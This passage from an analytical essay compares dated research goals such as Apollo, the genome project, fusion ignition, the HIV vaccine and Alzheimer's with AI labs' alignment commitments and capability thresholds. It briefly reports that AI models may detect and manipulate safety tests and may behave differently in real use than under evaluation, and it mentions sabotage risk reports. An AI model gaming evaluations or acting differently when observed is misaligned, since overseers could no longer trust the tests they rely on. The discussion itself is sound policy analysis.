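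That definition is clearer, but no single test can measure how much a model would accelerate a whole field, so staff have to estimate it from surveys, smaller tests and their own experience. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The policy also acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

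When evidence is ambiguous, a company that wants to release its next model has a reason to conclude that the threshold is still some way off. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, described how, under pressure from a launch schedule, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time". The arguments for each change often seemed logical. CAIB found the parallel with Columbia striking. An AI company could make the same mistake by revising its thresholds a little each time a model came close to one.

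Anthropic had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. It is much easier to tell whether a new model is clearly better than an old one than to tell whether it could double the pace of AI research. Acting before there is proof means that staff will sometimes do the work too early. That matters little for a sabotage report, which takes relatively little work, but a company may be less willing to take the same precaution when the safeguard is expensive or delays a release.

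## Why Apollo met its date

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, a little over five months before Kennedy's deadline. *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (Logsdon, 1970) recounts that within days newspaper columnists were arguing that the same concentration of effort could solve problems on Earth. A company that sets a date for solving an open research problem makes much the same argument. But NASA had advantages that most research programmes lack. Its engineers had worked out how they might reach the Moon before Kennedy promised a landing, and its administrator had talked the White House out of an earlier date.

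### A goal that NASA had already studied

NASA's planners settled on a lunar landing as a long-term goal in 1959. In January 1961 the agency asked a task group under the engineer George Low how it could be done, how long it would take and what it would cost. The group reported a month later that a safe landing would need no inventions or breakthroughs, according to Seamans (2005), in *Project Apollo*, a memoir by NASA's general manager at the time. If NASA joined spacecraft together in orbit, the group expected a landing in 1968 or 1969. If it flew directly to the surface on Nova, a rocket larger than any in development, the landing would come in 1970 or 1971. (Logsdon says that the group thought 1967 feasible, but Seamans reprints the group's chart, which has the later dates.)

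President Eisenhower had refused to pay for a Moon landing. His science advisers put the cost at $34 billion to $46 billion, and he did not think the scientific results would be worth that much. Kennedy put off the decision until the Soviet Union sent Yuri Gagarin into orbit on 12 April 1961. Eight days later he asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised Johnson that a landing would need rockets ten times as powerful as those the Soviets had, so the Soviet lead would matter less than in other contests.

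Kennedy picked the Moon partly because his experts thought the United States could get there first. When he announced the goal, the country had only 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, so the goal was extremely difficult. But engineers could already describe a path to it, so it was not extremely novel in Sitkin's sense.

### The margin in the date and the price

The draft of Kennedy's speech promised a landing in 1967. A congressman had told NASA officials that the Soviets were aiming for that year, the 50th anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. When NASA's administrator, James Webb, saw the draft, he called Kennedy's speechwriter to object, and they settled on the end of the decade. This gave the agency another two years to deal with surprises, according to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*. The landing came more than 18 months after the end of 1967, so it would have missed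 the original target.

Webb also left room in the budget. *Double It, Double It Again, and Again, and Once More* (Pielke, 2011) quotes an account by Glen Butts and Ken Linton in which NASA's estimators put the cost at almost $7 billion and managers padded this to between $10 billion and $12 billion. Within hours, Webb had raised it to $20 billion, calling the difference an "administrator's discount" on NASA's ability to predict costs. In another version, which *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* takes from a biography of Webb, the estimate went from $10 billion to $13 billion and then past $20 billion.

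Apollo cost $25.8 billion, including five landings after the first. That is 29 percent more than Webb's figure and nearly four times the estimators'. Low's group had also estimated $7 billion, but it left out the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practised joining spacecraft in orbit, and allowed too little for facilities and operations. The underestimate looks like the planning fallacy, and Webb corrected for it without knowing what the engineers had missed.

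The margin in Webb's estimate could have kept NASA from getting the project approved. Two days after Gagarin's flight, the estimate of more than $20 billion was enough to make Kennedy delay, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. An administrator who cared only about approval would have quoted the lower figure.

### What the country spent

The table gives Apollo's own budget line, from NASA's history *Chariots for Apollo*. The US fiscal year then began in July, so fiscal 1969 ended three weeks before the landing.

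| Fiscal year | Apollo budget | Event during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $0.1m | Early studies |
| 1961 | $1m | Kennedy announces the goal |
| 1962 | $160m | NASA chooses a company to build the main spacecraft |
| 1963 | $617m | Kennedy and Webb argue about priorities |
| 1964 | $2,273m | NASA cuts the number of test flights |
| 1965 | $2,615m | First Gemini flight with a crew |
| 1966 | $2,967m | Two Gemini spacecraft meet in orbit |
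| 1967 | $2,916m | Apollo 1 fire |
| 1968 | $2,556m | First flight of the Saturn V rocket |
| 1969 | $2,025m | Apollo 8 orbits the Moon |

These figures leave out buildings, government salaries and, in 1962, rocket development. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, a study based on NASA's budget documents, adds these items to reach the $25.8 billion total, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Casey Dreier estimates in *Project Apollo 1960*, the spreadsheet behind an earlier version of the study, that a programme taking up the same share of today's much larger economy would cost about $655 billion.

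NASA received 5.3 percent of the federal budget in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. At its peak, Apollo alone took 32 percent of federal spending on research and development. The workforce reached 390,000 in industry, 33,000 at NASA and 10,000 in universities, according to Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*.

The timing of the money mattered as well as the amount. Spending peaked three years before the landing, while engineers still had hard problems to solve. The Planetary Society argues that few NASA programmes since have had enough money when they needed it, and that most have missed their original schedules as a result.

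The date helped Webb protect this money. He told congressional committees that even a small cut would rule out a landing within the decade. Kennedy's own commitment was less firm than his speech suggested. Ten days after announcing the goal, he proposed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their countries fly a joint mission. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* interprets this as a search for a way out of the commitment.

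### Choices made to save time

NASA first planned to land an entire spacecraft on the Moon and fly it home. John Houbolt, an engineer at the agency, kept pressing for lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which the main spacecraft stays in orbit around the Moon while two astronauts go down in a small lander and later return to it. This saves a great deal of fuel. Going down from lunar orbit and back up takes a total change in speed of about 4 kilometres per second, and the exhaust of a suitable engine leaves at about 3. The rocket equation then gives

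mass before descent ÷ mass after return = e^(4/3) ≈ 3.8

Each tonne that makes the round trip therefore needs about 2.8 tonnes of fuel, before counting tanks and engines. The heat shield and the fuel for the journey home are heavy, so it made sense to leave them in orbit.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, opposed the idea, but NASA adopted it in 1962. The agency then no longer needed Nova, which Low's group estimated would probably have missed the date. But Kennedy's challenge upset NASA's plan to explore space in steps over several generations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012).

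The date also led to a dispute over how much other work NASA could sacrifice. In 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight, feared that Apollo would fall behind without another $400 million and asked to take it from other programmes, including science. Webb refused. Kennedy called them both to the White House on 21 November and recorded the conversation. He wanted Webb to treat the landing as NASA's top priority, and Webb answered that the priority was pre-eminence in space. Kennedy said that he was "not that interested in space" and that the Soviet Union had made the race a test of the two systems.

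Webb's objection was practical. Managers who cared only about the target might have cut two projects that were outside Apollo but could help it. Surveyor, an uncrewed lander, would show engineers what kind of surface the astronauts would land on. Work on Centaur, a rocket stage meant for uncrewed probes, would give NASA experience with liquid hydrogen, which two of the Saturn V's three stages would burn. According to NASA's account of the meeting, Centaur did help Apollo.

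Three weeks earlier, Webb had sent Kennedy cost estimates for different landing dates. Moving the target from late 1967 to mid-1967 would cost another $427 million, and moving it to late 1966 would cost about $1.7 billion more over two years. The second six months would have cost about three times as much as the first. Kennedy agreed to wait for the next year's budget. The extra money would probably have achieved little, because the lander was not ready until summer 1969. Its designers had to overcome basic technical problems, and according to NASA's account, more money could not have sped up their work.

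Holmes left in 1963, and his successor, George Mueller, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. Holmes had wanted more money to fix this, but Mueller changed how NASA tested its rockets. Engineers had expected to test the Saturn V's stages over several flights. Mueller ordered "all-up" tests, in which every stage was a working one from the first launch.

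Suppose three rocket stages are tested on the same flight, and each has a 90 percent chance of working. The probability that all three work is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, and one successful flight replaces three separate tests. But one faulty stage can destroy the others before anyone learns whether they work. NASA had planned six Saturn V flights without a crew but flew only two. This is good evidence for advocates of stretch goals, because the deadline led managers to a better method when working harder would not have been enough.

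On the second of those flights, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two engines shut down early and a third failed to restart. The next Saturn V still carried three astronauts around the Moon, on Apollo 8. The lander was late, so in August Low proposed sending the mission into lunar orbit without it. Managers made the flight conditional on the success of Apollo 7, an October test in Earth orbit, and Apollo 8 launched on 21 December.

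Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon without a lander was a serious gamble. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon in 1970, the crew survived by using their lander as a lifeboat. The same explosion on Apollo 8 would have killed its crew.

### The fire

Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died on 27 January 1967 when a fire broke out in their sealed Apollo 1 cabin during a countdown rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure and contained a lot of material that burned easily in oxygen. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove.

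President Johnson allowed NASA to investigate itself. Its review board could not identify the exact source of the fire, but thought an electrical fault was the most likely cause. It found serious failings in the spacecraft's design, workmanship and quality control, and criticised NASA for not treating the rehearsal as hazardous. It also found signs of haste. Test staff had received 209 pages of changes to the procedure the evening before, and four more pages that morning. The board concluded that the changes had not contributed to the accident, but had come too late for staff to become familiar with them.

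A year later, the Senate's space committee blamed a widespread failure to recognise the danger. But some managers knew the work was in trouble. In December 1965, Samuel Phillips, Apollo's programme director, had sent the spacecraft's builder a severe review of its delays, costs and workmanship. Congress learned about the review only after the fire.

As with Columbia, the schedule clearly affected how carefully people worked, but it is less clear that it caused the deaths. Mercury and Gemini, NASA's earlier spacecraft, also used pure oxygen, and several successful flights had made it seem safe, so an agency without a deadline might have kept using it. But an agency with more time would have found it easier to stop and fix the poor workmanship.

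After the fire, NASA flew no Apollo crews for 21 months while it made repairs. It fitted a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, removed much of the flammable material and replaced the pure oxygen used on the launch pad with a mixture containing nitrogen. By NASA's account, the fire set the schedule back by more than a year, though the landing may have been delayed by less because the lander was late anyway. Webb's extra two years let NASA make these repairs and still meet the date. With a 1967 deadline, managers would have had to choose between repairing the spacecraft and landing on time.

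### Did the goal motivate people?

In a popular story, a NASA janitor told Kennedy that he was helping to put a man on the Moon. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the quotation is apocryphal, but other employees said similar things at the time. *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon* (Carton, 2018) examines how employees came to see their work that way, even though a leader's grand vision can also make ordinary work seem trivial.

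Carton searched NASA documents, recordings, books and 95 published interviews, and concluded that Kennedy connected daily work to the goal in four steps. First, he reduced NASA's three broad aims to one, the advancement of science. Second, he turned attention to a concrete objective, landing on the Moon before 1970. Third, he presented the Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programmes as milestones towards that objective. Fourth, he presented the landing as a step forward for science. Employees who could see these connections described building circuits or keeping accounts as putting a man on the Moon.

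The milestones fit the experiment in which teams did better when they had near-term goals as well as a distant one. The first step is harder to believe, because the White House recording shows Kennedy pursuing the Moon to beat the Soviets, and Webb, the head of NASA, naming pre-eminence as NASA's main aim almost two years after Kennedy had supposedly dropped that aim. Employees may still have responded to the public message about science, whatever their leaders said in private.

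Carton studied one successful organisation and relied partly on what employees remembered afterwards. He acknowledges that people with bad experiences may be hard to find in the archives. The Apollo workforce shrank by 190,000 before the landing, and some of those who left might have described the work differently. Carton makes a good case that NASA's staff found their work meaningful, but the study can't show how much sooner they reached the Moon because of it.

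### The Moon and the ghetto

In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city neighbourhoods. He argued that nobody knew how to solve some of these problems, though many people blamed a lack of political will. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts great advances against disease with the lack of progress in how schools teach children.

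Logsdon had seen part of the difficulty in 1970. He thought an Apollo-like project should begin only when experts are confident it is feasible, and that the approach will fail if people have to change deep-seated behaviour. Yet he also listed parts of education among the problems technology might solve. In "Three rules for technological fixes" (*Nature*, 2008), Nelson and the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz used the teaching of reading as their main example of a problem that research had not solved.

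ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out their rules for recognising when research is likely to bring rapid progress on a social problem:

1. The technology itself largely contains the link between cause and effect. A vaccine works even in a badly run health system, while a reading method depends on the teacher, the pupil and the school.
2. People can judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
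3. Research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Apollo was well suited to a dated target. A rocket with enough thrust leaves Earth whatever people think of the programme, and anyone could see whether the astronauts had come home. Engineers were also already developing the core technology, the Saturn V's main engines, before Kennedy took office.

### Can alignment pass the same test?

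A supporter of an Apollo-style push would start with the first rule, arguing that if a company builds a good alignment method into training, every copy of the model benefits, and users don't have to understand the method any more than patients have to understand a vaccine. However, reinforcement learning from human feedback still depends on human judges. A better method might remove that dependence, but companies would still have to be willing to use it when it was expensive or delayed a release.

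The second rule is a bigger obstacle. Vaccines also have no single event like a landing that marks success, but doctors can count cases of disease. Safety researchers can likewise count failures that are common and mild enough to study. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a serious failure, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its serious failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to about 300 serious failures daily. The estimate also doesn't hold if the model behaves differently in real use than in tests, a problem NASA did not have with the Moon.

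The optimists have a better argument on the third rule than they might expect. Sarewitz and Nelson point out that the first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, long before anyone could explain how it worked. Alignment researchers can also keep improving their methods without a full theory of how models work. But these methods may not lead to the solution. The Saturn V was a much larger version of rockets that already flew, whereas supervising a system smarter than its supervisors may require a different kind of method.

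Low's group told NASA that it needed no breakthroughs, whereas OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that controlling superintelligence would take "scientific and technical breakthroughs". In OpenAI's defence, no feasibility study is complete. Low's group overlooked the special guidance equipment needed to approach and land on the Moon, and NASA developed it in time. But the rest of that plan looked sound. Even with a third of federal research money, Apollo could not speed up the difficult engineering of the lander. Extra compute might do equally little for an alignment team that is waiting for an idea.

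Sarewitz argues that when a problem fails the rules, its research programme should be described as a search for basic knowledge that may fail and can succeed only in the long term. This description is uncomfortable for alignment, since companies may build very capable systems before the research could succeed. The research can still be worth funding even if nobody can promise a solution by a given date.

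Some parts of alignment do satisfy the rules, such as finding faults that colleagues have planted in a model. To justify a date for the whole problem, a company would need a study like Low's that lists every step and judges frankly whether anyone knows how to do it. It would also need a leader willing to announce a later date than the enthusiasts wanted, as Webb did.

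## What happened to other research programmes with dates

Advocates of dated research goals usually cite Apollo, which was unusually well suited to a target date. Governments and international agencies have set dates for many other scientific and medical goals. The table lists seven well-known ones, only one of which was met on time.

| Goal | Date set | Date due | Result | How the sponsor reported it |
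|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence the human genome | 1990, revised in 1998 | 2005, then the end of 2003 | Finished in April 2003, apart from some hard-to-read regions | Announced success |
| Fusion ignition at the US National Ignition Facility | Mid-2000s | September 2012 | Reached in December 2022 | Admitted the miss and gave reasons |
| HIV vaccine | May 1997 | May 2007 | No vaccine yet | Did not mention the goal in its anniversary statement |
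| Prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease | May 2012 | 2025 | Two drugs that slow the early disease | Admitted a shortfall, then replaced the goal |
| Eradicate polio | 1988 | 2000 | Cases down by more than 99 percent, but no eradication | Moved the date |
| Treat 3 million people with HIV in poorer countries ("3 by 5") | 2003 | End of 2005 | About 1.3 million by the due date, 3 million about two years later | Admitted the miss and apologised |
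| Japan's "fifth generation" of reasoning computers | 1982 | 1992 | Working prototypes, but little practical use | Said that outsiders had exaggerated its aims |

The polio and "3 by 5" campaigns mainly had to deliver vaccines and drugs that already existed. Both still missed their dates, so a proven method does not guarantee that a programme will finish on time.

### The genome project finished early

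The Human Genome Project, a public international effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. Collins, Patrinos and colleagues (1998) brought the date forward to the end of 2003 in *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*. Francis Collins, the project's American director, called the new goals "ambitious, even audacious" in a press release from the US genome institute (NHGRI, 1998).

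Scientists had finished only about 6 percent of the sequence by then. To complete the rest in five years, they would have to work at more than 20 times their average pace so far. Goodman (1998) wrote in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* that the planners expected to need extreme diligence and effort.

Laboratories could already read DNA accurately, so the project did not depend on a new idea. They needed to read it faster and more cheaply, and they could measure their progress in letters per month. The project had also just met all the major goals of its previous five-year plan, which gave its leaders some evidence that their forecasts were sound. In Sitkin's terms, the goal was extremely difficult but not extremely novel.

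The project also gained a competitor in May 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, later named Celera, to sequence the genome within three years. The public project was working out where large pieces of DNA belonged before it read each one. Celera planned instead to break the whole genome into small fragments, read them all, and have computers put them in order.

NHGRI began preparing the plan well before Venter's announcement and spent a year and a half on it, so the earlier date may not have been a response to Celera. Competition had a clearer effect on the project's intermediate target. The 1998 plan called for a "working draft" by the end of 2001. In March 1999 the public project moved this to spring 2000, and in June 2000 the two teams announced their drafts together at the White House.

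The public draft had many gaps, which took almost three more years to close. Biologists could use it anyway because they knew where most of the gaps were. A rushed alignment method could be more dangerous, since its users might not know where it fails.

Even the Human Genome Project's 2003 result depended on what people meant by "finished". The sequence covered about 99 percent of the parts that contain genes, but about 8 percent of the whole genome, much of it highly repetitive, remained unread until 2022. It seems fair to count the goal as met, because the project had been open about the gaps and the machines of 2003 could not read those regions.

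### Ignition came ten years late

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which burn away the outside of a capsule of hydrogen fuel and make the rest implode. If the implosion is fast and even enough, some of the hydrogen fuses and heats the surrounding fuel until it fuses too, which is called ignition. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, ran a campaign to achieve ignition by 30 September 2012.

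Four months before the deadline, officials asked outside scientists to assess the campaign's progress and chances of success. It was the sixth such review since October 2010. According to *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012), the reviewers praised the laser and the quality of the measurements, but judged ignition "highly unlikely" even by the end of December.

The main problem was the computer simulations, which had predicted that the capsules would ignite or come much closer to igniting than they did. The team could fire only a limited number of shots and needed simulations to choose the next one, so inaccurate simulations made it harder to decide what to try.

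The design called for the capsule to implode at 370 kilometres per second. At speeds above about 300, material from the capsule's shell mixed into the fuel and fusion fell sharply. The simulations had predicted this only under more extreme conditions. A panel that reviewed the campaign after it ended also found much more mixing than expected, according to Nuclear News' *What's next for the inertial confinement fusion effort?* (2013).

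A manager could have truthfully reported that the campaign had reached 85 percent or 10 percent of its goal, depending on the measure. On a measure that combines the fuel's density and thickness, the team reached 85 percent of what ignition required. The pressure at the centre of the fuel was only a third to a half of what was needed. On the campaign's overall score, where 1 meant a shot that released a megajoule of energy as neutrons, the best result was about 0.1.

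The reviewers supported the team's plan to continue until December with thicker capsules and more laser power. If that brought no substantial progress, they wanted the programme to concentrate on the physics it had failed to predict. In effect, they recommended that NNSA replace its outcome goal with a learning goal.

Congress had also required an explanation if the campaign ran late. According to slides from NNSA, the agency had to describe the scientific and technical barriers, propose a new schedule, and give its administrator's best judgement of whether the facility could achieve ignition. In its December 2012 report, NNSA proposed three years of work aimed mainly at understanding the physics, and concluded that it was too early to say whether the facility could achieve ignition.

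A committee of the National Academies concluded that the missed deadline did not lessen the long-term technical prospects of this kind of fusion energy. That was a reasonable view, though supporters of a late programme could be expected to say something similar. On 5 December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Several of the 2012 reviewers had been optimistic about reaching ignition "within a few years", so even the outsiders who correctly predicted the missed deadline underestimated the delay.

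The length of the delay depends on how ignition is defined. A shot in August 2021 released about 1.3 megajoules, roughly enough for a full score on the campaign's scale. Most people use a stricter definition and date ignition to a shot 16 months later, the first to release more energy than the laser delivered to the target.

### The HIV vaccine had no known route

In his *Commencement Address at Morgan State University in Baltimore, Maryland* (1997), President Bill Clinton recalled that Americans had reached the Moon ahead of Kennedy's deadline, and set a goal of developing an AIDS vaccine within ten years. He said there were no guarantees, but that developing one was "simply a question of when".

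David Baltimore, the Nobel laureate who chaired the government's AIDS vaccine research committee, thought the timetable optimistic, according to *Stalled vaccine effort gets new boost in U.S.* (1997). He said researchers lacked knowledge, not money. Most vaccines prepare the immune system for a virus that it can often defeat anyway, but in nearly everyone with HIV, the immune system eventually fails to control the virus. A vaccine would therefore have to do much better than natural immunity, and nobody knew which immune response would protect people. Researchers had also been working with laboratory strains that were easier to neutralise than the strains infecting people.

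Jonathan Mann, who directed an AIDS centre at Harvard, blamed pessimism and complacency. He wanted large international vaccine trials to start immediately. Many researchers believed that only trials could reveal which immune responses mattered, and Mann argued that even a partly effective vaccine would be valuable.

Later trials gave some support to both. In 2007 a vaccine that had seemed very promising failed in a large trial called STEP. Fauci (2008), who led the responsible institute at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), called the result disappointing and said the field needed more basic research, much as Baltimore's diagnosis implied. But *National HIV Vaccine Awareness Day May 18, 2011* (Fauci, 2011) reported that in a 2009 trial with 16,000 people in Thailand, a vaccine prevented infection in a modest proportion of them. Researchers could not have learned that without a large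 trial.

A later South African trial of a similar vaccine found no protection. In July 2026, de Miguel wrote in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time* that no HIV vaccine had yet shown protective efficacy in large trials, a statement that gives little weight to the Thai result.

In his 2008 statement, Fauci also pointed out that it took 42 years to develop an effective measles vaccine and 89 years to develop one for whooping cough. Scientists isolated HIV in 1983, so an HIV vaccine that took as long would arrive in 2025 or 2072. Both older vaccines existed by 1997, so anyone choosing Clinton's date could have made the same comparison. It would have been only a rough guide, because biology had advanced a great deal, but it would have suggested a date well after 2007.

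The goal may still have helped. Clinton dedicated a new vaccine research centre at the NIH in June 1999, according to the White House. An independent group, the AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition (AVAC), published a progress report on each anniversary of the speech, and called the 2001 edition "6 Years and Counting" (Windy City Times, 2001). By 2007, global resources for vaccine development had quadrupled and researchers could run trials in Asia and Africa, according to AVAC's *AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition calls for renewed commitment to vaccine research* (2007).

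AVAC also said on the tenth anniversary that "we have fallen short of the goal". In the NIH's statement for the same day, Johnston, Nabel and Fauci (2007) described current trials and called the candidates "among the most promising we have seen". They warned that none of the trials was likely to lead immediately to a licensed vaccine, and they did not mention Clinton's goal or the deadline. The STEP trial stopped four months after the anniversary.

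The search may now lose support. Simon Collins (2026) reports in *New US HIV research plan* that the NIH's plan to 2030 moves away from basic and clinical science towards making better use of existing treatments.

### Alzheimer's and the change from "and" to "or"

In January 2012 the advisers on the first American national plan for Alzheimer's disease debated whether to aim for 2020 or 2025. A participant told Scientific American (*U.S. Aims for Effective Alzheimer's Treatment Strategy by 2020*) that the earlier date would add urgency, but that they had to balance this against scientific credibility. The Associated Press (2012) reported that some members thought 2025 was not aggressive enough. Neergaard (2012), in *US wants effective Alzheimer's treatment by 2025*, pointed out that the draft goals left out how the government would pay for the research.

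The research advisers then proposed a compromise in a 2012 Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) document, *Research Subcommittee Draft Recommendations and Feedback on Draft National Plan*. Scientists should be able to delay the disease substantially or slow its progression by 2020, and to prevent it and treat it effectively by 2025. The advisers called this "bold yet achievable" with enough money and a plan built around milestones. HHS adopted the 2025 goal that May.

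NIH funding for research on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024, or about 18 percent a year, according to *National Alzheimer's Project*, a June 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. For several years HHS also published targets and dates for some activities in an appendix to the plan, but it stopped in 2020 because the work was burdensome and few people seemed interested. GAO found that even the last version mostly lacked measurable near-term goals.

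By 2025 the programme had contributed to blood tests that help doctors diagnose the disease and to the first two approved drugs intended to slow it at an early stage, both of which had full approval by July 2024. The advisers' interim goal for 2020 may therefore have been met a few years late, depending on how much slowing is enough, but the 2025 goal was clearly missed.

The *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), which HHS published in April 2026, lists the original goal as "Prevent and effectively treat" the disease by 2025. A page later, HHS changes "and" to "or", restating the goal as "prevent or effectively treat". HHS then writes that Alzheimer's is "not yet entirely preventable or treatable" and celebrates the progress made.

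The change from "and" to "or" may be careless drafting, and the goal was missed either way. But "not yet entirely" makes the shortfall sound smaller than it is. Doctors can slow the early disease somewhat, and people can reduce their risk, but nobody can reliably prevent, stop or reverse it.

Outside advisers could have given a blunter assessment, but HHS suspended public meetings of the advisory council, the body best placed to judge the result, from January 2025 until February 2026. HHS also dismissed 11 of the council's 12 non-federal members in August 2025, the year the goal was due. GAO does not suggest that HHS took these steps to avoid criticism over the missed goal.

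HHS (2026) announced a new plan on 22 October 2026, with four goals instead of six. The research goal is now to accelerate "discovery and innovation to prevent and treat" dementia, according to *HHS Updates National Alzheimer Disease Plan to Prioritize Prevention* (Walters, 2026). As worded there, the goal has no date and names an activity rather than a result, so HHS can hardly fail to meet it as long as the research continues. The department has promised to measure progress towards each goal and report on it in 2027.

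### Four ways to report a miss

A sponsor that misses a date can admit it and give reasons, move the date, reword the goal, or make no statement.

Admitting a missed target is most useful to other researchers when the admission includes the reasons. The ignition reviews identified the simulations as the main fault, so scientists knew what to work on next.

Moving the date can be just as honest if the sponsor says plainly that the old one has passed and explains why. The polio campaign has moved its date several times since 2000. Each new date makes the next one less believable, but the campaign has always been open about its aim of eradication, and anyone can check the number of cases.

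Rewording a goal makes it harder to see that the goal was missed. Changing a goal is sometimes right, for instance when researchers learn that the original question was a bad one. Readers can judge the change if the sponsor prints the old wording beside the new, states whether it met the old goal, and explains the difference. In its April plan, HHS printed the two wordings side by side and partly reported whether it had met the old goal, but did not point out that "and" had become "or".

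It is easier to say nothing about an old goal when the people who set it have left. By 2007 Clinton had been out of office for six years, and NIH officials may not have regarded the goal as theirs. They did not mention it, even though anyone could tell from the lack of a licensed vaccine that it had been missed. AVAC did mention it, because it had been counting down to the date for years.

NNSA had less room to be vague because it had a numerical score, outside reviewers who put their doubts in writing before the deadline, and a legal duty to explain a delay to Congress. It may have been candid more because of these arrangements than because of its managers' character. An AI company that sets its own research goal and grades the result has none of these arrangements unless it creates them.

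### Dates for deciding whether to stop

In the examples so far, the date marked when a sponsor hoped to succeed. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the American military, also uses dates to decide whether to keep funding a team. Its programmes and its programme managers' appointments typically last a few years. Managers divide the work into phases and set a measurable test for the end of each. A team that passes gets a "go" for the next phase, and a team that fails may lose its funding.

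A rough calculation shows why this can work. Suppose that a project costs $10 million a year for four years and has a 20 percent chance of success. If the agency funds every project to the end, it spends $200 million for each success. Now add a test after the first year that stops 75 percent of the projects that would have failed, and wrongly stops 10 percent of those that would have succeeded. The share that continues is

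0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38

The average project now costs $21.4 million ($10 million + 0.38 × $30 million), and 18 percent succeed, so each success costs about $119 million.

A milestone with a poor test does harm. If it stops 25 percent of the bad projects and 40 percent of the good ones, each success costs about $263 million, more than with no test. A milestone for an unsolved problem could easily be this poor, because after a year a strange idea that might eventually work can look worse than a familiar one that won't.

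Reliable figures on how often DARPA stops projects are scarce, so it is hard to say how strictly it applies its tests. Even a reliable figure would be ambiguous, because an agency that stops 5 percent of its projects may be very good at choosing which ones to fund, or it may set tests that almost any project can pass.

The ignition reviewers similarly advised NNSA to redirect the programme if it made no substantial progress in the next six months. HHS has also turned to this model. Its new Alzheimer's plan includes up to $48.8 million for projects on earlier detection and intervention at ARPA-H, a health research agency modelled on DARPA.

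GAO recommended near-term goals for the whole Alzheimer's plan, each with a measure, a target level and a date. HHS replied that its agencies already had such goals and that another set would duplicate them. GAO's two examples were training more nursing assistants in dementia care and developing more ways to support caregivers. It gave no example for preventing or treating the disease. Useful milestones are much harder to write for that work, because researchers could set a date for completing a trial but can't promise that the drug will work.

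### The goals nobody remembers

We can't estimate how often dated research goals are met from the one success in seven, because these seven goals are famous, and goals often become famous for failing. Suppose that governments have set 200 dated research goals and met 120 of them. If each success has a 1 percent chance of becoming well known and each miss has an 8 percent chance, we would expect about one famous success and six famous misses, as in the table, even though governments had met 60 percent of their goals.

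The genome project's scientists met all the major goals in their plan for 1993 to 1998, but people rarely cite this success, perhaps because meeting a sensible five-year plan makes a dull story. Calculating a fair success rate would require a list of goals compiled when sponsors announced them, before anyone knew the results. No such list seems to exist for large research goals, and whoever compiled one would have to decide how ambitious a goal must be to count.

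The cases can still disprove some sweeping claims. Alzheimer's research received almost nine times as much money and missed its date, so a deadline and a large budget are not always enough. Ignition was achieved ten years late, so missing a date does not prove that a goal was impossible.

These cases cannot show whether the dates helped. Spending on HIV vaccines might have quadrupled without Clinton's speech, because the epidemic was growing and treatment was too expensive for most people who needed it. Politicians also tend to set dates for problems that already worry the public, and those problems attract money anyway. A better test would compare diseases that had a dated national goal with similar diseases that did not, but there may be too few such goals to give a clear answer.

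## OpenAI's four-year alignment goal and its 20% compute pledge

OpenAI announced its alignment goal on 5 July 2023 together with a budget of computing power. It thus avoided a mistake in the draft American goals for Alzheimer's disease, which did not say how the government would pay for the research. Within a year, both leaders of OpenAI's new alignment team had left and the company had broken up the team. People who knew the team's work said it never received the promised computing power, but OpenAI maintained that it was keeping its promise. People have interpreted that promise in several very different ways, so it is hard to tell who is right without some arithmetic.

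### The announcement

At the top of the announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to help develop methods and put them into use. It said the team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

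OpenAI aimed to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, rather than AI at about human level. It said in a footnote that it had chosen the harder target because it did not know how fast the technology would develop. If it did not become very confident in its solutions, it hoped the findings would at least help others plan.

Leike told AXRP that the planned automated alignment researcher should eventually take over 99 or 99.9 percent of the team's tasks. If people's time is the bottleneck, the team's output then grows by a factor of

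1 ÷ (1 − share of the work automated)

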